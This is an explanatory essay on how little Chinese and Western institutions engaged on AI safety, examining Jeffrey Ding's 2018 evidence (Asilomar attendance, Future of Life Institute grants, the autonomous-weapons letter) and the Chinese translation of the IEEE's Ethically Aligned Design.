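# Low engagement between Chinese and Western institutions on AI safety

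## What counts as engagement on AI safety, and who takes part

In *Deciphering China's AI Dream* (2018), Jeffrey Ding wrote that China seemed to have a low level of engagement with Western countries and institutions on AI safety across the private, public and academic sectors. Ding was then at the University of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, and his report was mainly about China's national AI strategy. He made this judgment in a single paragraph near the end, and in the next paragraph he listed signs of interest in AI safety within China. Whether the judgment was right, and whether it still holds, depends partly on what "safety" and "engagement" mean.

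AI safety is work to prevent serious harm from AI systems, whether through accident, misuse or loss of human control. AI ethics concerns the values AI should respect, such as fairness, privacy and accountability. AI governance is the broader use of laws, standards, institutions and company rules to steer the technology. It can serve safety or ethics, but also industrial growth or censorship.

Writers around 2018 often treated safety and ethics as one topic. Ding put both under one heading, as did the more than 30 Chinese academic and industry organisations behind a white paper on AI standards, which Ding translated for DigiChina's *Translation* (2018). The organisations reasoned that anyone with the right skills can build AI without expensive infrastructure, that its spread is hard to track, and that regulators must therefore turn to ethics to achieve public safety. A meeting about data privacy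 counts as engagement on AI safety under this view, but not under the narrower definition.

Engagement is contact that an outsider can observe between Chinese and Western organisations. Chinese organisations here are those in mainland China, and Western ones are those in North America or Europe, including international bodies led mainly from those regions. Hong Kong's universities are a separate case.

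### The main institutions

The State Council, China's cabinet, sets national AI policy. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a think tank within the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology, also tests AI models. The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, funded by the city government and the science ministry, develops large models and runs a yearly conference with a forum on safety. Shanghai AI Lab, also state-backed, exists mainly to advance Chinese AI but has published safety benchmarks, including one that tests whether a model will help with biological, chemical or cyber weapons. Staff at Tsinghua University's Institute for AI International Governance join unofficial talks with foreign experts. Concordia AI is an independent organisation in Beijing that works on AI safety and governance. Its founder is Brian Tse, whom Ding thanked for his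 points on safety.

Most of these profiles come from *Chinese AISI Counterparts*, a 2024 survey by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank. Ding's three sectors can overlap in China because, according to the survey, Chinese universities and companies tend to have closer links to the government than their counterparts elsewhere. A professor at Tsinghua, for example, may be both an academic and a government adviser.

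On the Western side, the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, has funded safety research and circulated open letters on AI. The IEEE, an international engineers' association headquartered in the United States, writes technical standards and produced *Ethically Aligned Design*, its guidance on the ethics of autonomous systems. AI safety institutes (AISIs) are government-backed bodies that study or test advanced AI for serious risks. Britain and the United States founded the first in late 2023, and China's counterpart, a network called CnAISDA, followed in February 2025 with former vice foreign minister Fu Ying among its leading figures, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025).

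### One word for safety and security

Mandarin has a single word, *anquan* (安全), for both "safety" and "security", so translators have to choose between them. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, notes in its translation of a draft Chinese AI law that the translator decided case by case. Ding now often writes "safety/security", as in issue #343 of his newsletter, *ChinAI*.

The choice between "security" and "safety" can change what a text appears to be about. In July 2017 the State Council issued its New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan, and DigiChina's *Full Translation* (2017) gave one section the heading "Establish an AI security supervision and evaluation system". Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes about AI risk, retranslated the section in a comment on a forum post, fortyeridania's *China's Plan to 'Lead' in AI* (2017). He changed the heading to "Establish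 an AI safety supervision and evaluation system" and said the main error in the earlier version was its constant use of "security". That word makes the section look like a programme for guarding the state and its networks, while "safety" makes it look like one for inspecting a technology that may go wrong. The original contains some of both, beginning with national security and state secrets, then turning to jobs and social ethics, and ending with test platforms and certification for AI products.

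Politics adds to the confusion over what AI safety means in China. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, whom *Chinese AISI Counterparts* cites, argues that the Communist Party's calls to keep AI "safe/secure, reliable and controllable" have historically referred more to national security and sovereign control than to technical safety. A CAICT white paper that appears in DigiChina's *Translation* (2019) lists flawed algorithms under *anquan*, but also the use of AI to censor information and monitor public opinion. According to CSET's introduction to its translation of a draft national standard, *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, the standard mainly aims to stop AI from generating content the Party finds objectionable. The standards that China's internet regulator released in March 2025 require developers to keep a bank of at least 2,000 test questions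 covering 31 risks, with violations of "core socialist values" listed first, according to China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025).

China Media Project, which studies Chinese media and political language, concludes that Western researchers have been too quick to see their own worries in Chinese documents. However, *China's Views on AI Safety Are Changing—Quickly* (Sheehan, 2024) found that safety had risen on Beijing's list of priorities, though it was still tied to geopolitical competition. *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) found growing concern in a new standards roadmap about abuse of open-source models and loss of control. Both readings can be right, because officials can add loss of control to their list of risks without removing political content. A count of Chinese documents that mention "AI safety" is therefore of little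 use without checking what each one covers.

### What the State Council promised in 2017

According to Ding, the plan was the first in which the Chinese government outlined measures for AI safety. The State Council planned for China to have initial ethical norms and regulations in some areas by 2020, a first set of AI laws and the capacity to assess and control AI *anquan* by 2025, and a more comprehensive body of law and ethical norms by 2030. Supervision would cover algorithms from design to use. Ding noted that the government gave no further specifics.

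The State Council was even vaguer about international cooperation. It said China would "actively participate in global governance of AI", study common problems and deepen cooperation on laws and rules. One of those problems appears in English as "robot alienation", a phrase that puzzled its first foreign readers. Wei Dai guessed that it meant robots developing values alien to human ones, while another reader passed on the suggestion that it meant workers losing their jobs to machines. The passage gives no date, partner or forum. Elsewhere in the plan, the State Council was more concrete about working with foreigners, but only on acquisitions abroad, joint research centres and technical standards. There it presented AI as a field in which China should build a "first-mover advantage". Although the plan is good evidence that the Chinese leadership had safety in view by 2017, it is weak evidence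 of any intention to work on safety with the West.

### Forms of engagement, from weakest to strongest

Contact can be ranked roughly by how much it requires of each side. Reading and translating require the least. Four Chinese specialists from CAICT, the Ministry of Public Security and other bodies cited Stanford University's AI Index and a German study of attacks on language models in a 2025 report on AI *anquan*. Ding took this as a sign that Chinese scholars and policymakers are "very plugged into" developments abroad. The citations do show that knowledge reaches China from abroad, but the German researchers did not have to do anything for that to happen, or even know about it.

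Attending a meeting shows that someone was invited, was allowed to travel and thought the trip worthwhile, but it shows little about what they do at home. China Media Project noted that the Chinese company Zhipu regularly sends people to international AI safety meetings, yet when the project tested Zhipu's model with a question about Taiwan's democratisation, it got the response that no such process existed.

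A signature on a public statement often represents only the signer, not their institution. MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) records that Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences signed both the 2023 call to pause giant AI experiments and a statement on the risk of extinction from AI. These signatures are good evidence of Zeng's views, but not of the Academy's. A missing signature is even harder to interpret, because the person may not have been asked to sign.

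Co-writing demands more, because the writers have to agree on wording, but a list of names on a cover can overstate how evenly they shared the work. In November 2026 Zeng and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge were two of the three co-leads of *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026), a report from the World Internet Conference, an international organisation based in Beijing. Its contributors include British, French and German experts, but its writing group consists entirely of people from Chinese universities and institutes and the Conference's own staff. According to a note in the report, its conclusions do not represent the position of any individual, institution or country.

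In a shared commitment, institutions or governments accept the same text as a guide to their own conduct. For example, China and Western governments signed the Bletchley Declaration, the statement from the first global AI safety summit in 2023. A signature shows that the parties agreed on the wording, but it doesn't show that they understand it the same way or follow it. Whether they understand it the same way is in serious doubt, because the Chinese version uses *anquan*, which can mean either "safety" or "security".

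Official talks between governments are called Track 1, and unofficial talks between scholars, former officials and other experts are called Track 2. Concordia AI's newsletter *AI Safety in China* reported the launch of a China–US dialogue on AI in May 2026. Talks of this kind show that both governments think the subject is worth their officials' time. They are usually private, so outsiders learn that a meeting happened but much less about what came of it.

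Joint testing is the most demanding form of engagement, since each side has to disclose its methods and perhaps give access to its models. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) quotes an agreement between the British and American AISIs to aim for at least one joint exercise on a publicly accessible model and to explore staff exchanges. Even between close allies, this was only a statement of intent. A completed joint test would show that the two sides trust each other and use comparable methods, but not that the tests catch the dangers that matter or that a company would hold back a model that failed.

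Rivals have some reason to cooperate on parts of AI safety. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), written by scientists from several regions, suggests that competitors could share information on verification mechanisms, risk-management standards and some risk evaluations, because progress in these areas gives a competitor little advantage. It cites the example of Boeing and Airbus, which compete for sales but share information on aviation safety.

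### Three explanations for little contact

If contact is scarce, Chinese institutions may care little about AI safety, they may care but work separately from Western ones, or they may seek contact but be excluded. People often confuse these explanations, although each calls for a different remedy.

Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI said in Carnegie Council's podcast *The State of AI Safety in China* (2024) that, after the launch of ChatGPT, some influential voices argued that China did not care about AI risks or was unlikely to act on them. Research inside China counts against this claim. According to Concordia's report, also titled *The State of AI Safety in China* (2024), Chinese researchers had published nearly 15 technical papers a month over the previous six months on the safety of frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models. Concordia wants cooperation and so has a stake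 in the answer, but sceptics can check the published papers. The commitment does look uneven. CAICT's first safety benchmark, in April 2024, included tests for a model's "appeal for power", but in the update a year later Ding found results only on hallucination, the invention of false facts.

The best evidence for the second claim is that Chinese and Western institutions are doing similar work separately. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) cites an assessment that Shanghai AI Lab's risk evaluations are converging with American and British ones and use shared methods. Working separately may even be sensible. In *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, Sheehan (2026) recommends "AI safety in parallel" as a modest and pragmatic course.

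The third claim requires evidence that Chinese institutions tried to engage. CAICT's white paper comes close to providing it. The white paper urged China to set up exchanges with "advanced countries and leading enterprises" and called for a dialogue between major governments, but this was a recommendation to China's own government, not a request to foreign ones. China's absence from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in 2024 is also inconclusive, because China had no official institute to send at the time.

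Ding's counts of attendees, grant holders and signatories cannot show whether a Chinese institution cares little about AI safety, prefers to work apart or has been kept out by others, because they leave out invitations, applications and refusals. Better evidence would be how the institution responds to a concrete Western offer, such as a place in a joint test, with visas and export licences already in hand. An institution that cares little will let the offer lapse and have no safety research of its own. One that prefers to work apart will have the research but decline, while one that has been kept out will have the research and accept. Such offers are rare, so the nearest substitute is a record of invitations, applications and refusals, compared with the institution's own safety research. The answer may well differ between a ministry, a company and a university laboratory.

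## The evidence behind the 2018 finding of low engagement

Ding supported his judgment with three figures. More than 150 people attended the Asilomar conference on beneficial AI in California in January 2017, but the only one from a Chinese institution was Andrew Ng, then chief scientist at the search company Baidu. The Future of Life Institute had funded 37 researchers and 45 scientific publications through its AI safety programme, and none of that research took place at a Chinese institution. The Institute also gathered signatures from 3,462 AI and robotics researchers for an open letter against autonomous weapons. Three of the signatories worked at Chinese institutions, all at the Chinese University of Hong Kong, and none worked in mainland China.

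From these figures Ding concluded that China "seems to have a low level of engagement" with the West on AI safety. He thanked Brian Tse of Concordia AI in a footnote to that sentence, so Tse may have done some of the counting. Ding put the claim cautiously, in a part of the report headed "Emerging engagement in AI ethics and safety". Readers who cite the sentence alone make him sound more certain and more negative than he was.

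### The counts against a baseline

A count of one or three is hard to interpret without knowing how many to expect. A table of national capabilities in Ding's report lists 39,200 AI experts in China, or 13.1% of the world total, compared with 26.2% for the United States, although he did not apply these figures to this question. If the conference, the grants and the letter had each drawn at random from the world's AI experts, about 13.1% of the names on each list would have come from China.

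| List | Total | From Chinese institutions | Expected at 13.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asilomar attendees, 2017 | more than 150 | 1 | about 20 |
| Researchers with safety grants | 37 | 0 | about 5 |
| AI and robotics researchers who signed the weapons letter | 3,462 | 3 (all in Hong Kong) | about 450 |

The gap between three signatures and 450 is too large to be due to chance. Chance is a more plausible explanation for the grants, because there were only 37. If grantees were drawn at random, each would have a 0.869 (1 − 0.131) probability of coming from outside China, and the probability that all 37 did would be 0.869³⁷, or about 0.6%. The 45 publications do not strengthen the result, because they came out of the same grants.

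The 13.1% is a rough baseline from a study by Tencent's research institute and the data company IT Juzi. Ding noted that Tencent's method focused on employees of AI companies, but the grants went mainly to academics. The share of presentations at the yearly conference of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence is a closer match for academics, and researchers at Chinese organisations accounted for 20.5% of those in 2015. On that baseline, the chance that none of the 37 grantees would be from China falls to about 0.02%. The Asilomar figure should be lower, because the guests included economists, lawyers, philosophers, investors and an actor. If only half of the guests were AI researchers, the expected number from China would be nearer ten than 20.

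More seriously, neither baseline counts the people who worked on safety. Open Philanthropy, an American co-funder of the grants, called AI safety research a "nascent field" and described the programme as the first to offer grants explicitly for mainstream academic work on it. Few researchers anywhere had a record in it, and China's share of those few may have been well below its share of AI experts. If China's share of safety researchers was under 7.8%, the chance of no Chinese grantee rises above 5%, the usual threshold for treating a result as more than luck.

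The arithmetic therefore shows that people at Chinese institutions were less likely than other AI experts to end up on these lists, but not why. They may have had little interest in safety, but the organisers' choice of guests, the language of the application, the rules on who could receive money or the politics of signing could also have produced the same numbers.

### Invitations to Asilomar

The conference was not open to everyone. The IIIM, an Icelandic research institute whose director took part, described the participants as "a select group". *Beneficial AI 2017* (Conn, 2017) listed a scientific organising committee of seven people, all of whom worked at American universities or companies. One of them, Francesca Rossi, was at IBM while on leave from the University of Padua. None of them worked in Asia, and people tend to invite those they know.

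The Institute also held a two-day workshop for its grant recipients at the same gathering, just before the conference. Conn's programme lists 25 grant winners who gave talks at the workshop, and all 25 appear on the list of conference attendees. About a sixth of the guests were therefore people the Institute had already funded, and the grant programme included no one at a Chinese institution. The first two counts partly overlap, though Ding presented them as separate evidence. A researcher who missed out on a grant in 2015 also missed one of the main routes to Asilomar in 2017.

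The Future of Life Institute's *Participants & Attendees* (2017), a set of short biographies, confirms that Ng was the only guest from a Chinese institution. It lists only one other guest from an East Asian institution, Yutaka Matsuo of the University of Tokyo. Japan is an American ally with a long record in AI and robotics, so political rivalry can hardly explain why it had only one guest. More likely, the organisers had few contacts in the region, which probably also explains part of the low attendance from Chinese institutions.

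Even Ng's presence was weak evidence of contact on safety. He was also an adjunct professor at Stanford, and he had left Baidu by the time Ding published his report. His panel was about how AI automates and augments work.

Ding counted institutions, so his figure leaves out people with Chinese ties who were at Western ones. Fuxin Li, who spoke at the workshop as a grant winner, had a doctorate from the Chinese Academy of Sciences but worked at Oregon State University. Dario Amodei, then at OpenAI, had worked at Baidu, and Martina Kunz, a doctoral student at Cambridge, had studied and worked at Tsinghua University. Ding was right to leave them out of a count of institutional engagement, since none of them could commit a Chinese organisation to anything. Still, ideas and friendships could pass between China and the West through such people without appearing in his figures.

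At least one Western participant thought the group was too small. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, then director of the Cambridge centre CSER, said in a statement published by the centre that he looked forward to "more partners from around the world" joining the conversation. He co-led a report with Zeng Yi nine years later.

### Rules for the grants

Applicants for the grants did not need an invitation. The Future of Life Institute's *Grants F.A.Q* (2015) welcomed applications from any country. The Institute promised not to penalise non-native English speakers, but every proposal had to be in English. A winner's institution also had to prove that it was equivalent to an American non-profit by supplying its charter and a list of its key staff and board members, plus a signed affidavit if it was a public university. It had to comply with the Patriot Act, the American counter-terrorism law. The Institute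 also warned that the US government restricts which foreign organisations American non-profits may fund.

Chinese universities could still apply. The Institute offered to find intermediaries to handle the money for applicants whose institutions had trouble qualifying, and it required the paperwork only after an award. But a scientist in Beijing faced more work and a less certain outcome than one in Boston. After the Institute's 2015 conference in Puerto Rico, Elon Musk announced the donation that funded the programme. Initial proposals were due on 1 March that year, so anyone outside the Institute's circle had less than two months to hear of the programme and write one.

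The number of Chinese applications would do much to explain why no Chinese institution won. Tegmark (2015) reported in *And the winners are…* that reviewers had chosen 37 teams from almost 300 proposals, about one in eight, but gave no breakdown by country. If Chinese institutions had sent in 39 proposals, which is 13.1% of 300, and the reviewers had treated them like any others, at least one would almost certainly have won. If they had sent six, the chance that all six would fail is about 45%, so the absence of a Chinese winner would not show that reviewers had treated them differently. If they had sent none, the explanation would be a lack of interest, the rules or low awareness of the programme in China.

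### Signatures on the weapons letter

Selection by the organisers matters least for the letter's count of signatories. The letter came out in July 2015 at a leading international AI conference, and researchers could sign it on the Future of Life Institute's website. According to the Institute's *Autonomous Weapons Open Letter* (2016), staff checked signatures by email, filtered out spam and duplicates, and had a member of a vetting team review the entries. Ding's figure of 3,462 is also plausible, because the Future of Life Institute (2017) reported more than 3,100 AI and robotics researchers among the signatories in August 2017, seven months before Ding gave that figure.

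This count is an imperfect measure of engagement with AI safety. The signatories of the letter, published by the Future of Life Institute, called for a ban on "offensive autonomous weapons beyond meaningful human control", which meant taking a public position on which weapons their own government should give up. That is a bigger step for someone at a Chinese state university than for someone at an American one. A researcher may also work hard on making AI reliable while believing that a weapons ban is unwise or none of their business.

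*Researchers in China pressured not to sign letter on 'killer robots'* (2015) suggests that the pressure was direct. The blog Pacific Sentinel posted it in August 2015, copying a Want China Times story that was itself based on the Hong Kong newspaper Ming Pao. The text doesn't name anyone who applied pressure or felt it, so the claim needs corroboration before it can be relied on. It would fit with Ding's count, in which all three signatories were in Hong Kong, where academics then had more political freedom than on the mainland. But three people are too few to support an argument about either place.

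### One organisation and three sectors

All three counts come from the activities of one American organisation, the Boston-based Future of Life Institute (2015). They would not include a Chinese laboratory's safety work with a British university or an international standards body. In the same part of his report, Ding noted that Chinese researchers were helping to translate the IEEE's *Ethically Aligned Design*, and that Chinese institutions were active in a new committee on AI standards under the International Organization for Standardization and the International Electrotechnical Commission. Wael Diab, a senior director at the Chinese company Huawei, chaired the committee, which was to hold its first meeting in Beijing in April 2018. A source told Ding that other participants had fought over both the chair and the location. Standards work covers much more than safety, but it is regular,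 formal contact with Western institutions that the three counts leave out.

Ding's conclusion covered the private, public and academic sectors, but the strength of the evidence varies widely between them. The evidence is strongest for academics, who could both apply for the grants and sign the letter. Those at Chinese institutions won no grants and added only three signatures.

The counts show little about companies beyond Ng's visit to Asilomar, because the grants went to academic and non-profit institutions or to independent researchers. A second letter on autonomous weapons, which Ding did not count, is a better measure of company engagement. UNSW's *World's tech leaders urge UN to ban killer robots*, a release from the Australian university where one of the organisers worked, reports that 116 founders and heads of robotics and AI companies from 26 countries wrote to the United Nations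 in August 2017. The Chinese version of the letter, the Future of Life Institute's *An Open Letter to the United Nations Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons*, lists two signatories from China, James Chow of UBTECH Robotics and Robert Li of Sankobot.

The two signatures show that the heads of Chinese companies could sign a foreign statement about weapons. The signatories asked for less than the researchers had in 2015. They begged governments to find a way to protect people from such weapons but did not spell out a ban. Two is also very few for an industry of China's size. Ding put China's share of the world's AI companies at 23%, which would imply about 27 of the 116. India, with a much smaller AI industry, had nine. The founders' letter therefore shows that Chinese companies were not wholly absent, but it supports Ding's view that their engagement was low.

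Ding's report contains no measurement of engagement by public bodies, though he may well have been right about them. Few officials of any country went to Asilomar. Jason Matheny, who ran a research agency for the American intelligence services, and Irakli Beridze of the United Nations were there, but a conference with so few government guests is weak evidence about Chinese ministries. Governments could not apply for the grants, and the letter count covers individual researchers. Ding's only evidence on the Chinese government was the State Council's 2017 plan, which made vague promises of cooperation.

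### Discussion inside China

Ding distinguished low engagement with the West from a lack of discussion within China. Near the start of his report, he listed four common myths about Chinese AI, including that there is "little to no discussion" of AI ethics and safety in the country.

His main evidence was *Artificial Intelligence: A National Strategic Initiative for Artificial Intelligence*, a book published in November 2017. Its authors came from Tencent, one of China's largest internet companies, and CAICT, the government think tank. One chapter discussed the Asilomar principles in detail, although hardly anyone from China had attended the conference that produced these 23 guidelines for safe and beneficial AI ten months earlier. The authors also called for "strong regulations" and "controlling spells" for AI.

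Reading is still the weakest form of contact, and the book had aims beyond common safety. Another chapter urged China to take the lead on AI ethics and to stop following other countries on AI legislation, which Ding read as a bid for the strategic high ground. A country that wants to lead on AI ethics has reason both to study foreign principles and to write its own, so the book is consistent with either later cooperation or later rivalry.

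CAICT launched the book at a seminar on AI and the law, where speakers expressed different views. Shen Weixing, dean of the law school at Tsinghua University, said that the development of AI was a social trend that people should embrace and not worry about too much. Li Guobin, president of a Beijing institute for communication law, wanted scholars to deal with the legal and policy problems before they arose. Representatives of the Supreme People's Court also attended. Ding relied on a published summary, which may have understated or exaggerated the differences between speakers. Still, a seminar with judges, a law dean and Tencent's chief researcher is good evidence that people in China were discussing the subject. It is not evidence of engagement with Western institutions, because the people Ding named were all Chinese.

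A few months after the report, Ding translated an essay that went much further into the long-term risks, written by Zhao Tingyang, a philosopher at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences. Ding's title, *The Bostrom of China?*, compared Zhao to Nick Bostrom, the Oxford philosopher whose book *Superintelligence* (2014) had made the dangers of AI that far exceeds human ability a serious academic topic.

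Zhao began with four nearer-term worries: the choices facing self-driving cars, unemployment, weakening relations between people, and AI weapons. He then treated superintelligence as a threat to human existence and proposed conditions for surviving it. Humans would need almost limitless energy, such as from very efficient solar power, so that they and the machines would not compete for resources. Engineers would have to build a kind of bomb into AI systems to destroy any that tried to rewrite its own program. Neither would be enough without a new politics, which Zhao based on *tianxia*, or "all under heaven", his idea of a single political order for the whole world.

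Western readers of Bostrom would recognize the first two conditions, since he also worried about competition for resources and about systems that alter themselves. The third comes from Chinese political thought and has no close counterpart in the Asilomar principles. Zhao had identified the same problem as the researchers in Oxford and Boston but reached partly different answers, and more contact might have led them to exchange these ideas earlier. Ding admitted that he had never heard of Zhao until a friend passed him the essay, although a professor of political philosophy told him that Zhao was very influential in China. If a specialist who read Chinese and was looking for this material could miss it, researchers who read only English had almost no chance of finding it.

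Ding said as much the following year in an interview with the Future of Life Institute, *China's AI Superpower Dream with Jeffrey Ding* (2019). He explained that the comparison with Bostrom had been a headline to attract readers, and that he hadn't followed Zhao's work since. But he had found another case in Zhou Zhihua, a well-known computer scientist at Nanjing University, who had argued in an influential Chinese computing publication that researchers should not even touch some kinds of "strong AI". As far as Ding knew, no one abroad had looked at the essay before he and his colleagues went searching. He said he had "updated significantly" after reading more, and that "maybe we just haven't looked hard enough" for work that might be under way elsewhere.

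He also thought that in 2018 he had given too much weight to the central government's policies and too little to companies and local governments. This matters especially for his judgment on the public sector, for which the State Council's plan was almost his only evidence.

These corrections all concern what people in China were writing and doing. They don't change the counts, and Ding did not withdraw his claim about engagement. When asked whether China had anything like the Future of Life Institute or his own institute at Oxford, he replied "probably not, at least not yet". Chinese companies, universities and government advisers had by then published AI principles that resembled Western ones, and the interviewer, Lucas Perry, asked how much these could ease the rivalry with the United States. Ding answered that such statements "don't have teeth" unless someone pays for research on the problems,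 for unofficial diplomacy and for technical meetings between researchers.

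## The Chinese translation of Ethically Aligned Design, 2016–2019

The clearest example of Chinese contact with a Western institution in Ding's 2018 report is the translation of the IEEE's *Ethically Aligned Design* (EAD). Ding wrote that a "wide range of Chinese AI researchers" were involved, but that other Chinese AI leaders dismissed "calls for regulation and philosophizing". How much engagement the translation shows depends on what EAD was, how much of it the researchers translated, and whether anyone in China used it.

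### How the IEEE wrote the document

The IEEE launched its Global Initiative on the ethics of autonomous and intelligent systems in April 2016. Committees of volunteers each wrote a section on one topic, setting out the problems they saw and some "candidate recommendations" for each. The first version, IEEE's *Ethically Aligned Design* (2016), came out on 13 December 2016, and the IEEE invited public comments until 6 March 2017. A second draft followed a year later. The finished text, which the IEEE calls the first edition, appeared on 25 March 2019, according to CSER's *IEEE Ethically Aligned Design published* (2019). Several researchers at CSER, a Cambridge centre, contributed to it.

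| Version | Date | People involved | Sections | Public feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Version 1 | December 2016 | over 100 | 8 | over 200 pages |
| Version 2 | December 2017 | more than 250 | 13 | over 300 pages |
| First edition | March 2019 | more than 1,000 | 11 | none sought before release |

EAD is not binding. In the summary of version 2, the IEEE stated that the document was neither an IEEE standard nor a code of conduct, and that it did not represent the organisation's position. But the Initiative also proposed formal standards, and by the end of 2017 the IEEE had approved 11 projects to write them, on subjects such as transparency, data privacy and algorithmic bias.

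The IEEE describes the people who translated EAD into Chinese as members of the Initiative, which suggests that they had direct contact with it. The translation alone would not show this, because the IEEE published every version under a licence that lets anyone copy and adapt the text for non-commercial purposes. A Chinese university could therefore have translated EAD without speaking to the IEEE.

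### The section on artificial general intelligence

Most of EAD is about ethics, including personal data, law, employment, and the values that designers build into machines. One of the eight sections of version 1 deals with AI safety in the narrow sense. That section covers superintelligence and artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning future systems that are highly capable across many domains.

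In version 1, the committee behind this section wrote that unintended behaviour becomes more dangerous as systems pursue more complex objectives with more autonomy and in more domains, and that adding safety to a capable system after building it may be difficult. It also wrote that researchers will face progressively harder ethical and technical safety problems, and that future systems may change the world as much as the agricultural or industrial revolutions did. In version 2, the committee wrote that developers could probably not align every AGI design with human interests, so they should study how different designs perform as they become more capable. Another committee called for meaningful human control over autonomous weapons.

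A translation of the 2016 draft would thus have presented the problem of losing control of AI to Chinese readers under the name of a respected engineering body. The problem would have been a small part of what they read, since the AGI section takes up seven of the draft's 136 pages.

The 2019 first edition of IEEE's *Ethically Aligned Design* omitted the chapters on AGI, autonomous weapons and extended reality. According to the acknowledgements, they were left out "for timing reasons" and might appear later, once they had passed review. The finished text is therefore weaker evidence of engagement on AI safety than the drafts are, and it has no chapter on loss of control to cite as common ground between China and the West. The IEEE has since returned to safety in general terms. In 2023 its executive committee agreed on a renewed programme, the IEEE Global Initiative 2.0, which is to promote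 a "Safety First Principle" in the design of AI.

### What the researchers translated

Apart from Ding's remark, the only evidence of the translation is a line in the summary of version 2, where the IEEE reported that it had supported members who were translating the executive summary of version 1 "into multiple languages". It did not list the languages. Neither the IEEE nor Ding named a translator, gave a publication date or said where to find the Chinese text.

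If both accounts describe the same work, the researchers translated much less than Ding's wording suggests. The executive summary is 13 pages long, about a tenth of version 1. It lists the issues each committee raised but leaves out the recommendations. A Chinese reader of the summary would have learned of the four worries about AGI but not how the committee proposed to address them.

Ding's wording gives some support to this reading. He used the programme's name from version 1, the "Global Initiative for Ethical Considerations in Artificial Intelligence and Autonomous Systems", which the IEEE had changed to the "Global Initiative on Ethics of Autonomous and Intelligent Systems" by version 2. But he wrote in the present tense in March 2018, three months after the IEEE had reported the work on the summary, so some of the researchers may have moved on to a longer text or to version 2.

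Ding's source may have been Danit Gal, who chaired the Initiative's outreach committee and lived in Beijing. He specially thanked her for comments that led him to rewrite significant parts of his report. Gal was well placed to know who was translating what, but she also had a reason to present Chinese participation as broad. "A wide range" doesn't specify how many people or institutions were involved.

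Later Chinese writing gives a glimpse of how EAD reads in the language. *我国人工智能伦理监管需求分析及对策研究* (2021), an article on the ethical regulation of AI in a Chinese engineering journal, refers to EAD as 《人工智能设计的伦理准则》, roughly "Ethical Guidelines for the Design of Artificial Intelligence". Whether the first translators chose this title is unclear, but it departs from the English in three ways:

- *Rengong zhineng* (人工智能) means "artificial intelligence", a term the IEEE used in version 1 and deliberately avoided from version 2 onwards.
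- *Lunli zhunze* (伦理准则) means "ethical guidelines" or "ethical norms". It sounds closer to a code of conduct, which the IEEE said EAD was not.
- Nothing in the title corresponds to "aligned", the word that ties ethics to the problem of making a machine's goals match human ones.

The article uses *renquan* (人权), the ordinary Chinese term for human rights, and presents EAD as a leading example of documents that require AI not to infringe them. Chinese specialists evidently knew this part of the IEEE's message by 2021, but they could have taken it from the English original, so the article does not prove that anyone read the translation.

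A translation is good evidence that some people in China thought the text worth reading and wanted colleagues who don't read English to be able to read it. It doesn't show that engineers changed their designs or that Chinese opinions changed the IEEE's text. Showing the latter would require Chinese comments on a draft and revisions that followed from them. Readers who waited for a translation of version 1 had less than three months to comment on it, so most of any influence they had would have had to come through version 2 or committee membership.

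### Chinese members and the charge of Western bias

The IEEE received many complaints that version 1 was too Western. It accepted the criticism and explained that the first 100 members had come largely from North America and the European Union. *Robots bring Asia into the AI research ethics debate*, a November 2017 report by Sharma, quotes Pascale Fung of the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology as saying that East Asian countries, including China, had taken very little part in setting international standards. Sara Mattingly Jordan, who was collating the responses to version 1, told Sharma that "it would be great if we can get China on board". Her remark, made a month before version 2 came out, suggests that Chinese researchers had not yet joined in large numbers.

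The IEEE did recruit some Chinese members. Its December 2017 background note lists China, Japan, South Korea, India and Brazil as sources of new members, while the summary of version 2 leaves out India and adds Mexico, Russia, Iran, Thailand and Israel. Neither gives the number of members from any country. If China's share of the members had matched its 13.1% share of the world's AI experts, about 33 of the 250 would have been Chinese.

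The Initiative's leadership fell well short of that share. Of the 17 executive committee members the IEEE named in December 2017, only Gal appears to have had a post at an institution in mainland China. According to her profile at Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, she was a Yenching Scholar at Peking University and an adviser to Tsinghua University's iCenter. She also served on the policy, mixed-reality and autonomous weapons committees, and chaired the group writing P7009, a planned standard for designing autonomous systems that fail safely.

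P7009 is closer to AI safety than most of EAD. The IEEE wanted the group to produce procedures for measuring, testing and certifying how well a system fails safely. Someone based at two Beijing universities led this work, which linked China and a Western institution on safety. But the link depended on one person, and neither university had to commit to anything. The IEEE stated that the views in EAD were those of the individuals who wrote it, not their employers.

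The IEEE and Arisa Ema (江間有沙) of the University of Tokyo described the purpose of Gal's outreach committee differently. In the summary of version 2, the IEEE said that the committee was to find and include work on AI ethics by women, people of colour, students and other groups. Ema (2018), in *IEEE Global Initiativeの活動について*, a presentation to a Japanese government panel, described it as a way to reach countries beyond Europe and the United States, such as Brazil, China and African countries. She said this was part of a strategy to make the Initiative's work a de facto standard by involving many people and considering how to spread the ideas as well as what they should be. On her account, outreach to China was partly a way to win users for a text that others had largely written. Neither the IEEE nor Ema said that the committee organised the Chinese translation, though doing so would have fitted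 its purpose.

Konstantinos Karachalios, head of the IEEE's standards association, told Sharma that the Chinese side had "a big interest" in the ethical aspects but not in the political ones. He thought freedom was both an ethical and a political matter, but said the IEEE had to respect the Chinese side's reluctance to discuss politics and still find a way to talk. His approach made contact easier, at the risk that the two sides would agree on a vocabulary while avoiding the question of what a government may do with AI.

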